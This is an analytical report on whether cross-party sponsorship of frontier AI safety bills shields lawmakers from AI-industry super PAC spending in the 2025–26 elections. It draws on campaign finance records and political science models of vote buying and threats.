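# Does bipartisan sponsorship protect supporters of AI bills from election spending?

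## AI bills, their sponsors and the super PACs that oppose them

Frontier AI bills impose duties on companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence models, such as publishing a safety plan, admitting auditors, or reporting serious incidents to a government agency. New York and California have enacted laws of this kind, and members of Congress have drafted national versions. Lawmakers who sponsor such bills now face well-funded opposition in elections. In August 2025, investors and executives from the AI industry launched a network of super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. In this report, "targeting" means spending by such a committee to defeat a candidate because of the candidate's position on AI legislation.

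One proposed defence is cross-party sponsorship, where Republicans and Democrats sponsor the same bill. An opponent who wanted to punish the sponsors would then have to campaign against politicians in both parties, and might anger both. Whether this works depends on how American legislatures record support for a bill and how the parties choose their candidates.

### Sponsors, cosponsors and votes

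In Congress, the lead sponsor is the member who introduces a bill. Each bill has one formal sponsor, though two members often share the work and present themselves as co-leads. Cosponsors are members who formally add their names, either when the bill is introduced or later. The lead sponsor usually negotiates the text, recruits colleagues and defends the bill in the press. Cosponsors do not have to do any of this, or even vote for the bill. They can ask the chamber to remove their names, and the request goes into the public record. State legislatures divide the work in a similar way but have their own rules and terms, such as "authors" and "coauthors" in California.

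Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Brian Schatz led the CHATBOT Act, a Senate bill on children's use of AI chatbots, and one other senator from each party cosponsored it, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026).

Bipartisan sponsorship is separate from bipartisan voting. Members sponsor a bill voluntarily and early, whereas the floor vote comes late and is open to every member present. A majority party that controls the agenda can write and introduce a bill without consulting the minority, whose members may still vote for it because it is popular at home or because amendments have met their objections. So a bill can pass with many votes from both parties even if all its sponsors belong to one. A Republican and a Democrat can also introduce a bill together and win little support in either party.

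Congress has passed some AI measures almost unanimously. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* mentions tallies of 99–1 and, for the Take It Down Act, a law against publishing intimate images without consent, 409–2. It is hard to single out one member of such a large majority, but a sponsor is an easy target and can remain one even after the bill has changed. New York's RAISE Act is the clearest case. Governor Kathy Hochul pressed lawmakers to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties before she signed it. The industry's main super PAC supports the final law, as CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) explained. But it spent heavily against Alex Bores, who had helped lead the bill in the state Assembly, largely because he had pushed for the stricter version.

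Cosponsors may also be exposed to election spending, though the evidence for this is weaker. Robert Peters, an Illinois legislator, faced millions of dollars in super PAC spending when he ran for Congress. Asked why in WILL's *Why did super PACs spend millions lying to Illinois voters?*, he cited a cryptocurrency regulation law he had cosponsored and voted for, his work on AI regulation, and his statements on Palestinian human rights. His account therefore doesn't show how much cosponsoring the law contributed to the spending.

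### Primaries and safe seats

Parties mostly choose their general election candidates in primaries, and states differ over who may vote in them. In a closed primary, such as New York's, only registered members of the party may vote. In an open primary, such as Wisconsin's, any voter may vote in either party's primary, but not both. California and Washington use a top-two primary, in which all candidates appear on a single ballot open to all voters, and the two with the most votes go on to the general election even if they belong to the same party. Other states use hybrids, such as North Carolina's system, which lets voters who belong to no party choose one party's primary to vote in.

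Primary rules determine which voters an attack has to persuade. A super PAC opposing a Republican sponsor in a closed primary needs arguments that work on registered Republicans, and Democrats who like the bill cannot vote for the sponsor. In an open primary, some of those Democrats could vote for the sponsor if they were willing to give up their vote in the Democratic primary. In a top-two primary, the sponsor faces the whole electorate at once, so the idea of opposing someone "in a party's primary" applies less well.

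A safe seat is one that a party is almost sure to hold, so the primary usually decides who serves. (In a top-two state, two members of the same party can face each other in November, so the general election may decide instead.) A super PAC that wants to remove a lawmaker from a safe seat therefore usually has to do it in the primary. Turnout is lower there, and the candidates share a party label, so voters can't use party to choose between them and advertising can have more influence.

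Spending in a safe-seat primary does not alter the balance between the parties. Bores sought a Manhattan seat in Congress and lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, but Democrats could expect to hold the seat whichever of them won. Only spending in contested general elections can shift a House majority, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that these races had received 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending a week before the vote. This matters for the proposed defence because a party leader concerned mainly with the majority has less reason to resent a fight in a safe seat than in a marginal one.

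However, a seat that is forecast to be safe can still be lost. Republican senator Darline Graham lost South Carolina in November 2026 despite late help from a committee close to the main industry network. Donald Trump had carried the state by 18 points two years earlier, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler noted in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

### Leading the Future and Public First Action

Two networks dominate election spending on AI. Each has an affiliated super PAC for each party, which works only in that party's races. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, which map the networks' money, describe most of the structure below.

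| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | August 2025 | November 2025 |
| Leaders | Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt | Brad Carson and Chris Stewart |
| Democratic affiliate | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican affiliate | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| Other arms | Build American AI, a nonprofit for issue advertising; Building the Future, a late addition for candidates who favour data centers | Public First PAC, which works with both parties |

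Leading the Future is a super PAC that began with a promised $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the Palantir cofounder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the software company Perplexity, according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Its leaders had worked for politicians in both parties, Vlasto for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, and Moffatt for the Republican Mitt Romney. In the first quarter of 2026, the network sent $5 million to each of its two party affiliates, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

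The affiliates let one group of donors tailor separate messages to Republicans and Democrats, usually without mentioning AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* described American Mission praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior" while Think Big attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a contractor to the immigration authorities. The same donors were paying to help a Trump ally in one primary and to exploit Democrats' anger at Trump's immigration policy in another.

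The design comes from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, for which Vlasto also works. Fairshake and its affiliates put $133 million into the 2024 congressional races. They spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a progressive Democrat, in California's Senate primary, and $40 million to help a Republican unseat Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. According to a Los Angeles Times count, Fairshake's candidates won 52 of the 61 races in which it spent at least $100,000. That record overstates its power to decide elections, because a group that backs many likely winners will have a high success rate even if its advertisements have no effect.

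Winning races was only part of the purpose. In *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, the blogger danieleth describes the strategy as setting incentives for politicians. The advertisements need not convert voters to the industry's view of crypto or AI, so long as politicians conclude that siding with the industry is safer. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds*, ordinary partisan super PACs want their party to win and do not push its candidates toward any position beyond what plays well with voters. A single-issue group, by contrast, can reward and punish politicians in both parties. If danieleth is right, a few conspicuous defeats might frighten many lawmakers who never face an advertisement themselves.

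Public First Action was founded in response. ArcaMax reported that Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, initially planned two super PACs, one for each party, to counter "anti-safeguard" money. The parent organization is a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors, but the AI company Anthropic has disclosed giving it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) states that neither gift may be used to influence the election of any candidate. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* pointed out that many news articles had assumed otherwise. Even with this restriction, money reserved for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to Public First PAC, which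 passed nearly everything it raised that quarter to the Democratic affiliate, according to figures in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

The networks' main policy dispute is over preemption, the power of a federal law to displace state laws on the same subject. Leading the Future wants a single national framework. At its launch, its leaders complained of a "patchwork of regulation", and both Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had earlier supported a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Vlasto told CNBC that the group does not oppose state laws as such, and cited its support for the final RAISE Act. Public First Action defends state laws for now. Anthropic (2026) listed the priorities it shared with the group when it announced its first gift: transparency from frontier developers, export controls on AI chips, targeted rules on biological weapons and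 cyberattacks, and opposition to preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". Carson has said that preemption would be natural once the federal government had a comprehensive approach.

The two networks' positions are closer than the advertising suggests, and both favour protections for children. They disagree about how much federal regulation must exist before state rules are preempted. A sponsor can therefore face election spending from either side, because a preemption clause that satisfies the industry's network may provoke the groups that want stricter rules.

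Some smaller groups do not try to be bipartisan and have no allies in the opposite party to lose. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that favours regulation, bought $2.5 million in advertisements against two Republican senators, as Gold (2026) reported in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*. On the other side, Innovation Council Action, which the White House adviser David Sacks backs, planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda.

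### The proposed defence and the views against it

Set out in full, the case for cross-party sponsorship is a chain of four claims:

1. If a bill has sponsors from both parties, an opponent who wants to punish them must enter Republican primaries as well as Democratic ones.
2. Fighting in both costs the opponent more. Some of the cost is money, and some is partisan blowback, the penalties that a party's leaders, donors or candidates impose on a group that has attacked their own side or helped the other.
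3. Facing that cost, the opponent attacks the sponsors less often or less heavily.
4. Sponsors who expect fewer attacks stay with the bill, and the coalition holds even when one party's donors or leaders turn against it.

Each claim depends on the one before it, and any of them could fail on its own. The first assumes that the opponent wants to punish sponsors in both parties, but defeating one sponsor might be enough of a warning. The last assumes that coalitions break because their members fear super PACs. A Republican might instead abandon a bill because the president dislikes it, and lower spending on primary advertisements would not change that.

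Bipartisan sponsorship may make little difference to election spending. Both large networks already have a committee for each party's primaries, so they have done much of the organising needed to spend in both. Leading the Future says it aims to elect supporters of a federal AI policy from both parties, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026), so it has to work on both sides whoever sponsors the bills. Lawmakers may also fear the money less than they once did. After the midterms, Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, said in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* that members would be much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters than of pro-AI spending. He was not discussing sponsorship, but if he is right, lawmakers have less need of any protection it offers.

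Cross-party sponsorship could even expose the sponsor whose party is more hostile to the bill, which on frontier AI bills will often be the Republican. NOTUS sorted 256 members of Congress by their public statements and bills. It found nearly 70 percent of the Republicans generally positive toward AI and fewer than 15 percent critical, while nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were critical. The sorting was subjective, as its author concedes, and a member can be positive about AI and still want safety audits. Still, a Republican who sponsors such a bill is likely to differ from most party colleagues, and a primary challenger can use that.

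Democrats can be exposed in the same way when a bill would preempt state laws. In 2026, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts joined the Republican Jay Obernolte on a draft national framework that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. ArcaMax reported that opposition grew after the draft was released, much of it from her own party, and that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours stricter rules, had already begun an advertising campaign in her state. The advertisements pressed her to oppose a ban on state laws but did not try to unseat her. In *The Flood*, Leicht worries that other politicians who care about frontier safety but depart from the orthodox view on other AI questions may see such attacks and decide that new coalitions are not worth the trouble.

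Others want one party to claim the issue. An opinion article in Common Dreams called on Democrats to lead on AI while Trump aligned himself with Silicon Valley. An adviser to a progressive member of Congress told Axios for *Inside Democrats' AI division* that many congressional Democrats see AI and affordability as winning issues. The 2026 results strengthened their case. Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that voters' hostility to data centers helped shape the election. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, then called on the new House majority to make protection from "AI billionaires" a top priority. All this implies that a party with a popular cause may see little reason to share the credit, though it is not an argument against Republican cosponsors as such. Schneier, writing before the vote in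 *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, saw an opportunity for candidates of either party.

One party would struggle to pass an AI bill through Congress alone, because most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster and a president of the other party can veto whatever passes. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, made the point about the 60 votes after the election and urged advocates of regulation to seek a broad coalition. His employer benefits when strict bills stall, so there is reason to be wary of his advice, but he is right about the votes. In a state where one party holds the governorship and comfortable majorities in both chambers, a frontier AI bill can become law without a sponsor from the other party. The case for recruiting one there depends on the protection it gives the bill's supporters from election spending.

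## Theory: what it costs a super PAC to oppose sponsors in both parties

Whether a Republican cosponsor protects an AI bill's supporters depends on how much a super PAC stands to lose by attacking them. Besides spending money on advertising, the super PAC may help the wrong party win a seat, lose the goodwill of party leaders, or lose donors. The last two losses are the main forms of partisan blowback, and they are the ones cross-party sponsorship is most likely to increase.

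### Four costs of an attack

The price of a race is what a super PAC must spend on advertisements, mail, polling and staff to have a serious chance of beating the sponsor. It depends on the cost of airtime in the district, how well voters know the sponsor, how much the sponsor's allies can spend in reply, and whether a credible challenger is already running. It doesn't depend on who else sponsors the bill. Each added sponsor gives a super PAC that wants to oppose them all one more race to pay for, whether that sponsor is a Republican or a Democrat. Working in a second party adds some overhead, but the two large networks' party affiliates already cover most of it.

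The risk of handing a seat to the other party depends on the kind of election. In a general election, money spent against a Republican helps a Democrat, and in a marginal district it may decide who holds the seat. A hard-fought primary in a marginal district carries a smaller risk, since the winner may be the weaker candidate in November. In a safe seat's primary, such as the one Bores lost, the risk is close to zero, so an opponent who plans to fight in such primaries can ignore it. The bill's supporters could restore the risk by recruiting sponsors from marginal districts, though those members may be the most reluctant to invite a fight. Even there, losing the seat matters only to a super PAC that prefers one party or depends on people who do.

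Party leaders' goodwill matters to a super PAC because the leaders control things its donors want. They influence which bills reach the floor and what goes into the large packages that Congress has to pass, and Leading the Future wants Congress to pass a national framework for AI. Leaders can also refuse to meet a group's representatives or warn the party's consultants not to work for it. If leaders would retaliate against a group for attacking one of their members, a group that attacks a bill's sponsors in both parties risks retaliation from both parties' leaders.

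It is uncertain how readily politicians hold such grudges. In *Commitment and the Campaign Contribution Contract*, McCarty and Rothenberg (1996) studied conventional PACs, which give limited sums directly to candidates. They argued that members of Congress and interest groups find it hard to commit to long-term bargains. If so, a PAC whose contributions had disfavoured an election's winner would not have to regain the winner's favour with contributions at the next election. They tested this on roughly 115,000 decisions by large corporate, labour and trade PACs about contributions to long-serving members between 1977 and 1986, and found that legislators' willingness to punish was "marginal".

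That is evidence against a large loss of goodwill, but a PAC that gave the wrong candidate a few thousand dollars caused much less offence than a super PAC would by spending millions to end someone's career. McCarty and Rothenberg also looked at how individual members treated PACs, whereas the proposed defence relies on leaders punishing a group on a colleague's behalf. *Either with Us or Against Us*, an analysis of companies' contributions and policy positions and of roll-call votes in Congress, offers the defence more support. It found that a company's money had some effect on the individual politician who received it, but a larger effect at the level of the party. If Republicans treat an interest group's money as a sign of which party it sides with, the group could lose the goodwill of many Republicans by attacking one. Still, a group that the party regards as an ally may easily explain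 an attack on a member whose bill the party dislikes.

The best evidence on lost donors is Li's *How Internal Constraints Shape Interest Group Activities* (2018). Li studied "access-seeking" PACs, which give to politicians to get a hearing and depend on voluntary donations from people such as a company's employees. Using donation records, Li compared how giving changed over time between groups of donors and found that partisan donors held money back when their PAC contributed to the opposite party. In a separate survey, Li found that donors to corporate PACs knew how their PAC divided its money between the parties, and an experiment gave the same result as the donation records.

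A network such as Leading the Future instead relies mainly on a few very rich donors. They knew from the start that it would work in both parties, so they are less likely to be surprised and leave, but losing one of them would cost more than losing thousands of employee donors. The donors Li studied also disliked seeing their money go to the other party's politicians, whereas a super PAC that opposes a Republican sponsor in a safe seat's primary is helping another Republican. A Republican donor has more reason to resent the network's spending on behalf of Democrats, which would continue even if no Republican ever sponsored an AI bill.

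### A worked example

In an example with made-up figures, a bill has four sponsors, and the races against them would cost a super PAC $2 million, $3 million, $4 million and $5 million, or $14 million in all. Each attack on a Republican would also lose the super PAC goodwill that it values at $3 million, meaning it would pay that much to avoid the Republican leaders' anger. This loss affects the decision to attack even though no money changes hands. Attacking a Democrat would cost only the money spent on the race.

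| Price of the race | All four are Democrats | The two dearest are Republicans | The two cheapest are Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2M | $2M | $2M | $5M |
| $3M | $3M | $3M | $6M |
| $4M | $4M | $7M | $4M |
| $5M | $5M | $8M | $5M |
| **Attacking all four** | **$14M** | **$20M** | **$20M** |
| **Cheapest single attack** | **$2M** | **$2M** | **$4M** |

Two Republican sponsors raise the cost of attacking every sponsor by $6 million, whichever two they are. But a super PAC that hopes to frighten many politicians by defeating a few, as danieleth described Fairshake's strategy, can pick just the cheapest race. If the Republicans are the two most expensive sponsors to oppose, the cheapest race is still the one against the $2 million Democrat, so having Republican cosponsors doesn't protect that Democrat.

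If the two Republicans are the sponsors who would otherwise be cheapest to attack, the cheapest attack costs $4 million. That is only $2 million more than when all the sponsors were Democrats, because the super PAC switches to a Democrat once the Republicans become too expensive. Greater anger among Republican leaders would not raise this minimum. If each attack on a Republican cost $30 million in goodwill, attacking all four sponsors would cost $74 million, but making an example of one would still cost only $4 million. The Democrat who costs $4 million to attack now has the most to fear. When all the sponsors were Democrats, two colleagues were cheaper to attack and therefore likelier targets.

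Whether the extra $2 million prevents an attack depends on how much the super PAC values making an example of sponsors. If it values that at $3 million, it will attack when the cost is $2 million but not when it is $4 million. If it values that at $10 million, it will attack in both cases. A super PAC may also pay more to defeat a well-known lead sponsor than an obscure cosponsor, because the lead sponsor makes a better example.

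Bipartisan sponsorship protects sponsors better if a defeat in one party doesn't deter the other. Republicans might learn little from a Democrat's defeat in Manhattan, since they answer to different voters and donors. The super PAC would then have to beat one sponsor from each party, which would cost $9 million whichever party's sponsors are cheaper to beat. Deterring Democrats from backing an all-Democratic bill would have cost $2 million. But if the super PAC can stop the bipartisan bill by deterring Democrats alone, it can ignore the Republican sponsors and save the money it would have spent against them.

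The calculation favours the defence by assuming that Democratic leaders don't mind attacks on Democrats. If they mind as much as Republican leaders mind attacks on Republicans, attacking four Democrats costs $26 million, the same as attacking two Democrats and two Republicans. Recruiting Republicans then adds nothing unless moderate anger in both parties hurts the super PAC more than intense anger in one. That is possible, because a group that has fallen out with only one party can still work through the other. But bipartisan sponsorship also lets a super PAC attack one sponsor from each party and present itself as even-handed. Party leaders may forgive that more easily than a campaign against their party alone.

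### When party leaders dislike the bill

The example so far assumes that Republican leaders want to protect the bill's Republican sponsors. If they dislike the bill, they may be pleased to see its sponsors punished, and the $3 million becomes a benefit to the super PAC. Attacking all four sponsors then costs a net $8 million, less than the $14 million for a bill with only Democratic sponsors.

The cheapest target also changes if the Republicans are the two most expensive sponsors to attack. The $4 million Republican now has a net cost of $1 million and replaces the $2 million Democrat as the cheapest target. If the Republicans are the two cheapest, attacking the $2 million Republican earns the super PAC goodwill worth $1 million more than the race costs, so it would have a reason to attack even if the result deterred nobody else. In both cases the Democrats are safer than before, but only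 because their Republican colleagues are more exposed, which gives a Republican who foresees this a good reason not to sign.

Party leaders may disagree about a sponsor. A president may want the sponsor beaten, while congressional leaders may prefer to keep an incumbent and avoid an expensive primary. The super PAC cares about the net effect of their reactions, which may be close to zero. Incumbents have some claim to their party's help whatever bills they sponsor, but a state legislator running for Congress, as Bores was, has a weaker one. Recruiting Republicans in a state legislature may therefore give less protection than recruiting members of Congress, even if the leaders in both places feel the same about the bill.

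Voters' reactions can also raise or lower the cost of opposing a sponsor. A super PAC has to spend more to beat a sponsor whose party's primary voters like bipartisan work. If those voters resent it, the super PAC can spend less and use the bipartisan work against the sponsor in its ads.

### Diluting the risk and raising its price

Adding sponsors to a bill can protect each of them even if an attack costs the same. Suppose a super PAC can afford one attack and picks its target at random from the bill's sponsors. Each sponsor has a 25 percent chance of being attacked if there are four sponsors and a 12.5 percent chance if there are eight, regardless of whether the added sponsors are Democrats or Republicans. So if sponsors of bipartisan bills are attacked less often on average than sponsors of other bills, the reason may be that bipartisan bills have more sponsors.

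Spreading the risk across more sponsors also doesn't reduce the number of attacks. The super PAC can still make an example of one sponsor, and other lawmakers still see a colleague lose. To prevent the attack, the bill's supporters have to make it cost more than the example is worth to the super PAC, which means raising the cost of opposing the cheapest target. Adding a Republican cosponsor from a district where campaigns are expensive may slightly reduce the average sponsor's risk, but it doesn't raise that cost.

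Adding sponsors protects some sponsors more than others, because super PACs don't choose their targets at random. If the bill gains a fifth sponsor whom the super PAC could oppose for $1 million, the Democrat who would cost $2 million to oppose is safer, but the super PAC can now make an example of a sponsor for less money. A fifth sponsor who would cost $6 million to oppose would barely protect that Democrat. Lead sponsors probably gain less than cosponsors, because adding names to a bill doesn't make its best-known advocate less prominent. Nobody gains much if the super PAC can afford to attack every sponsor.

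### Buying votes in a model without parties

*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) presents a well-known model of lobbying in which a group trying to buy a majority in a legislature may save money by buying more votes than it needs. The result holds when a rival always gets a last chance to break the coalition with its own offers. This might also seem to support recruiting sponsors in both parties.

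In a simple example, seven legislators have no opinion of a bill, one group wants to pass it, and a rival is willing to spend up to $12 million to stop it. The bill needs four votes. If the group buys exactly four, the rival can defeat the bill by winning back any one of them, so the group has to offer each legislator about $12 million, or $48 million in all. If it buys five, the rival must win back two, so $6 million each is enough, for a total of $30 million. With six legislators the total is $24 million, and with all seven it is $21 million. The saving shrinks if the extra legislators dislike the bill, because the group must then pay them to overcome their objections.

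The vote-buying model does not take party labels into account. In *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019), a legislator supports the bill if the supporters' offer plus the legislator's own leaning toward the bill exceeds the opponents' offer. Seven Democrats therefore cost the same as four Democrats and three Republicans with the same leanings. If the Republicans like the bill less, they cost more, and the supporters do better to recruit extra Democrats. The model leaves out any fear the opponents may have of angering party leaders, so it cannot show that cross-party support is worth more than the votes it brings.

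The economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman disputed the assumption that the two groups make their offers in turn, arguing that nothing stops them from approaching legislators at the same time. Fehrler and Schneider tested both versions in a laboratory, where participants played the competing groups and a fixed rule decided how the legislators voted. As predicted, participants bought supermajorities when they took turns, and most predictions about how their strategies would change between situations held. The predictions of the exact number and size of the offers were less accurate, and the model's predictions were less accurate overall when both sides moved at once. In *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000), Groseclose and Snyder corrected an error in one of their original propositions by adding an assumption about which coalition members receive payments.

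Later research on vote buying still focuses on the number of votes a buyer needs. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) models a single buyer who cannot observe how much each committee member dislikes a proposal. When members vote simultaneously, a buyer who wants to be certain of success must bribe at least 50 percent more members than the number of votes required.

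Other models do include parties. *A Theory of Competitive Partisan Lawmaking* (Krehbiel, Meirowitz and Wiseman, 2013) gives the minority party a right to amend the majority's proposal and allows the parties to compete with resources. In the published version (2015), either change by itself makes outcomes more moderate and less lopsided. That gives a bill's supporters a reason to consider the minority's wishes, but the result concerns the content of laws, not an outside group's decision about whom to oppose at the next election.

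### Threats that never appear in spending records

A super PAC can influence lawmakers with money it never spends. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) proposes this as an answer to the old puzzle of why interest groups give so little compared with what they seem to gain. In 1998, for example, the American sugar industry gained more than $1 billion from a federal programme of subsidies and trade protection, while its PACs contributed $2.8 million over that two-year election cycle.

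In Chamon and Kaplan's model, an interest group makes offers to two candidates in a general election. Each offer depends on the positions that both candidates take. A candidate may therefore support the group's policy in order to receive its money, or to keep the money from going to the opponent. The median voter, whose vote decides the election, chooses candidate A over candidate B when

*b + ε + W(τ_A) − W(τ_B) + m_A − m_B > 0.*

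Here *b* is the electorate's average leaning toward A, and *ε* is a random shift in opinion. *W(τ)* is the value voters place on a candidate's support for the group's policy, which falls as that support rises because voters dislike the policy. *m* is the money spent on each candidate's behalf. A dollar given to B hurts A as much as a dollar given to A would help, so a threat to fund B can change A's position as much as a gift to A of the same size.

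Chamon and Kaplan give the example of a group that contributes $2,000 to the stronger candidate and threatens to give $10,000 to the weaker one if the stronger refuses to support its policy. The stronger candidate offers as much support as a $12,000 contribution without a threat would have bought. The weaker candidate receives nothing but offers as much support as $8,000 would have bought, because refusing would raise the group's contribution to the rival from $2,000 to $10,000. Only the $2,000 appears in federal records. In close races, the group may get support from both candidates without giving anything to either.

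Only a group that will help whichever candidate adopts its policy can make such threats. Chamon and Kaplan call this a special interest group. A general interest group, by contrast, cares about issues on which politicians have fixed views, so it wants one side to win. In their model, it never funds the other side's candidates. It gives to its own side in close races and stays out of lopsided ones, whatever the candidates promise on other subjects.

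A super PAC that is unwilling to help Democrats cannot credibly tell a Republican sponsor that it will fund a Democrat in November. It also has little leverage over a Democratic sponsor, because it will back the Republican in a close race even if the Democrat abandons the bill. A super PAC willing to help both parties can threaten both sponsors, so being a Republican gives a sponsor no special protection from it in a general election. Fairshake made such threats believable by helping to unseat Sherrod Brown.

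Primaries give a partisan group much of the leverage it lacks in general elections, because it can oppose a Republican sponsor by funding another Republican. Chamon and Kaplan mention the Club for Growth, a conservative group, and MoveOn.org, a progressive one, among the organisations that have tried to punish incumbents. They note that this often happens in primaries, "which we do not model". So their finding that Republicans are protected from a partisan super PAC applies only to general elections, which matter least to members in safe seats. Even in a primary, though, the super PAC needs a plausible challenger, so a threat against a popular incumbent with no serious rival may not be credible.

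Threats also weaken the benefit of adding more sponsors. A super PAC with $5 million in reserve can threaten each of ten lawmakers with the full $5 million, as long as each expects to be the only one who defies it. Chamon and Kaplan applied the same reasoning to the sugar industry. In 1998 its 17 PACs had $800,000 in reserve, which would amount to $348 million in threats if the winner of each of the 435 House races feared the whole sum. After allowing for contribution limits, Chamon and Kaplan estimated that the threats could have reached $48 million, about 40 times what the PACs actually gave in House races. No such limits apply to a super PAC's independent spending. Ten sponsors can reduce the threat to each of them only if they commit themselves together, so that the super PAC has to divide its $5 million among them.

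The proposed defence depends most on party leaders being able to punish a super PAC, which the model leaves out. Its special interest group cares about policy and money. The model also assumes that the group will carry out its threats. Once a lawmaker has defied a real super PAC, however, an attack costs money and may not change the bill. The super PAC's main reason to attack is to make its next threat believable. If lawmakers think the anger of party leaders will hold it back, they have less reason to give in, so cross-party sponsorship could weaken a threat before any money is spent. But lawmakers would have to believe that leaders would defend that particular sponsor over that bill.

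The model has only one interest group, whereas two large networks spend on opposite sides of AI policy. Under the voting rule above, only the difference between the candidates' spending matters, so a rival group that promised to match every dollar would cancel the threat. Public First Action's affiliates could in principle do that for a Democrat supported only by Democrats. A sponsor who can count on matching money has less need for a colleague from the other party.

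Chamon and Kaplan's evidence comes from contributions to House general elections between 1984 and 1990, long before super PACs existed. They counted a PAC as a special interest group if it gave each party between 25 and 75 percent of its money, and found that such PACs rarely funded both candidates in the same race. Even in races where the winner took 51 percent of the vote or less, contributions to one candidate that offset contributions to the other made up only 7.4 percent of the money these PACs gave. Special interest PACs gave most to candidates who won easily, and more partisan PACs gave most in close races. Both patterns fit the model. But a PAC that only wants access to the likely winner would also have little reason to fund the loser, so the patterns don't prove that threats caused them.

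Direct evidence of threats is mostly anecdotal, as Chamon and Kaplan acknowledge. Their main example is tobacco. After Democrats backed laws and lawsuits that hurt the industry, the Democratic share of contributions from tobacco PACs fell from 49 percent in 1990 to 21 percent in 1998, while total giving almost quadrupled. The money still went mainly to candidates who won by wide margins, which suggests the PACs cared more about influencing winners than about changing who won. The PACs might have shifted their giving to punish past votes, to warn against future ones, or to find more sympathetic politicians.

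Chamon and Kaplan predicted that large groups might spend less after the 2010 court rulings that removed limits on independent spending, because they could get the same results by threatening to spend more. It is therefore hard to interpret a super PAC's decision to spend nothing against Republican sponsors of AI bills. Republican leaders may have deterred it. It may also have frightened the sponsors into accepting a weaker bill, or found a Democrat who was cheaper to beat. It would help to compare the bills' original and final texts and to know which Republicans considered sponsoring a bill and then declined, but campaign finance records include neither the texts nor those names.

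## Spending records: whom the AI super PACs backed and opposed in 2025–26

Campaign finance records show which candidates a super PAC paid to help or defeat, but not why it left a sponsor alone. A super PAC that buys advertising for or against a federal candidate must report the purchase to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), name the candidate, and state whether the purchase was in support or opposition. Journalists and activists then add up the reported spending by candidate and party.

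Spending totals from federal records are minimums because some spending is not reported to the FEC. Committees report their spending on state races to state agencies, and a nonprofit can often praise or criticise a politician in an issue advertisement without reporting the cost. In May 2026, Leading the Future endorsed 16 state legislators in eight states, all Republicans, and used its nonprofit, Build American AI, to promote them through "paid awareness campaigns" of undisclosed cost, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a log of the networks' spending.

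The records also contain little information about who produced the advertising. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis of FEC data, reports that American Mission paid $17.4 million through one Delaware company and Think Big paid $21.3 million through another. Shanna Ports of the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog that has filed a complaint about the practice, suggested that the firms doing the work might not want the public to know who they are. She was guessing, but consultants who fear losing their own party's business would have that motive. If consultants can stay anonymous, party leaders lose one way of punishing a super PAC.

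### Money by party

Leading the Future gave its Democratic and Republican affiliates $10 million each in the second quarter of 2026, Axios reported. Think Big, the Democratic affiliate, had received $24.5 million from the super PAC by mid-October, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), a tally of the committee's filings.

By early July, the network had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans, $7.2 million supporting Democrats, $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans, according to Citation Needed. More than 60 percent of its spending had gone into Democratic contests, although Republican candidates had received more support. Nearly all the difference came from the campaign against Alex Bores in New York.

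The balance also varied by state. The Texas Tribune found that the network had backed only Republicans in Texas as of mid-March. American Mission accounted for more than three-quarters of the money that AI-linked super PACs had spent on the state's congressional races. It concentrated on open seats, spending about $747,000 on Chris Gober, $579,000 on Tom Sell and $511,000 on Jessica Steinmann. In Illinois, the network backed two Democratic former members of Congress, Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean.

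The three Republicans the network backed in Texas and North Carolina at the start of March all won, as Axios reported in *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season*. Later that month, Bean won and Jackson lost. By late May, candidates backed by the network had also won Republican primaries in Georgia and a Democratic primary in Oregon, and Axios concluded in *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* that it had done better in Republican contests.

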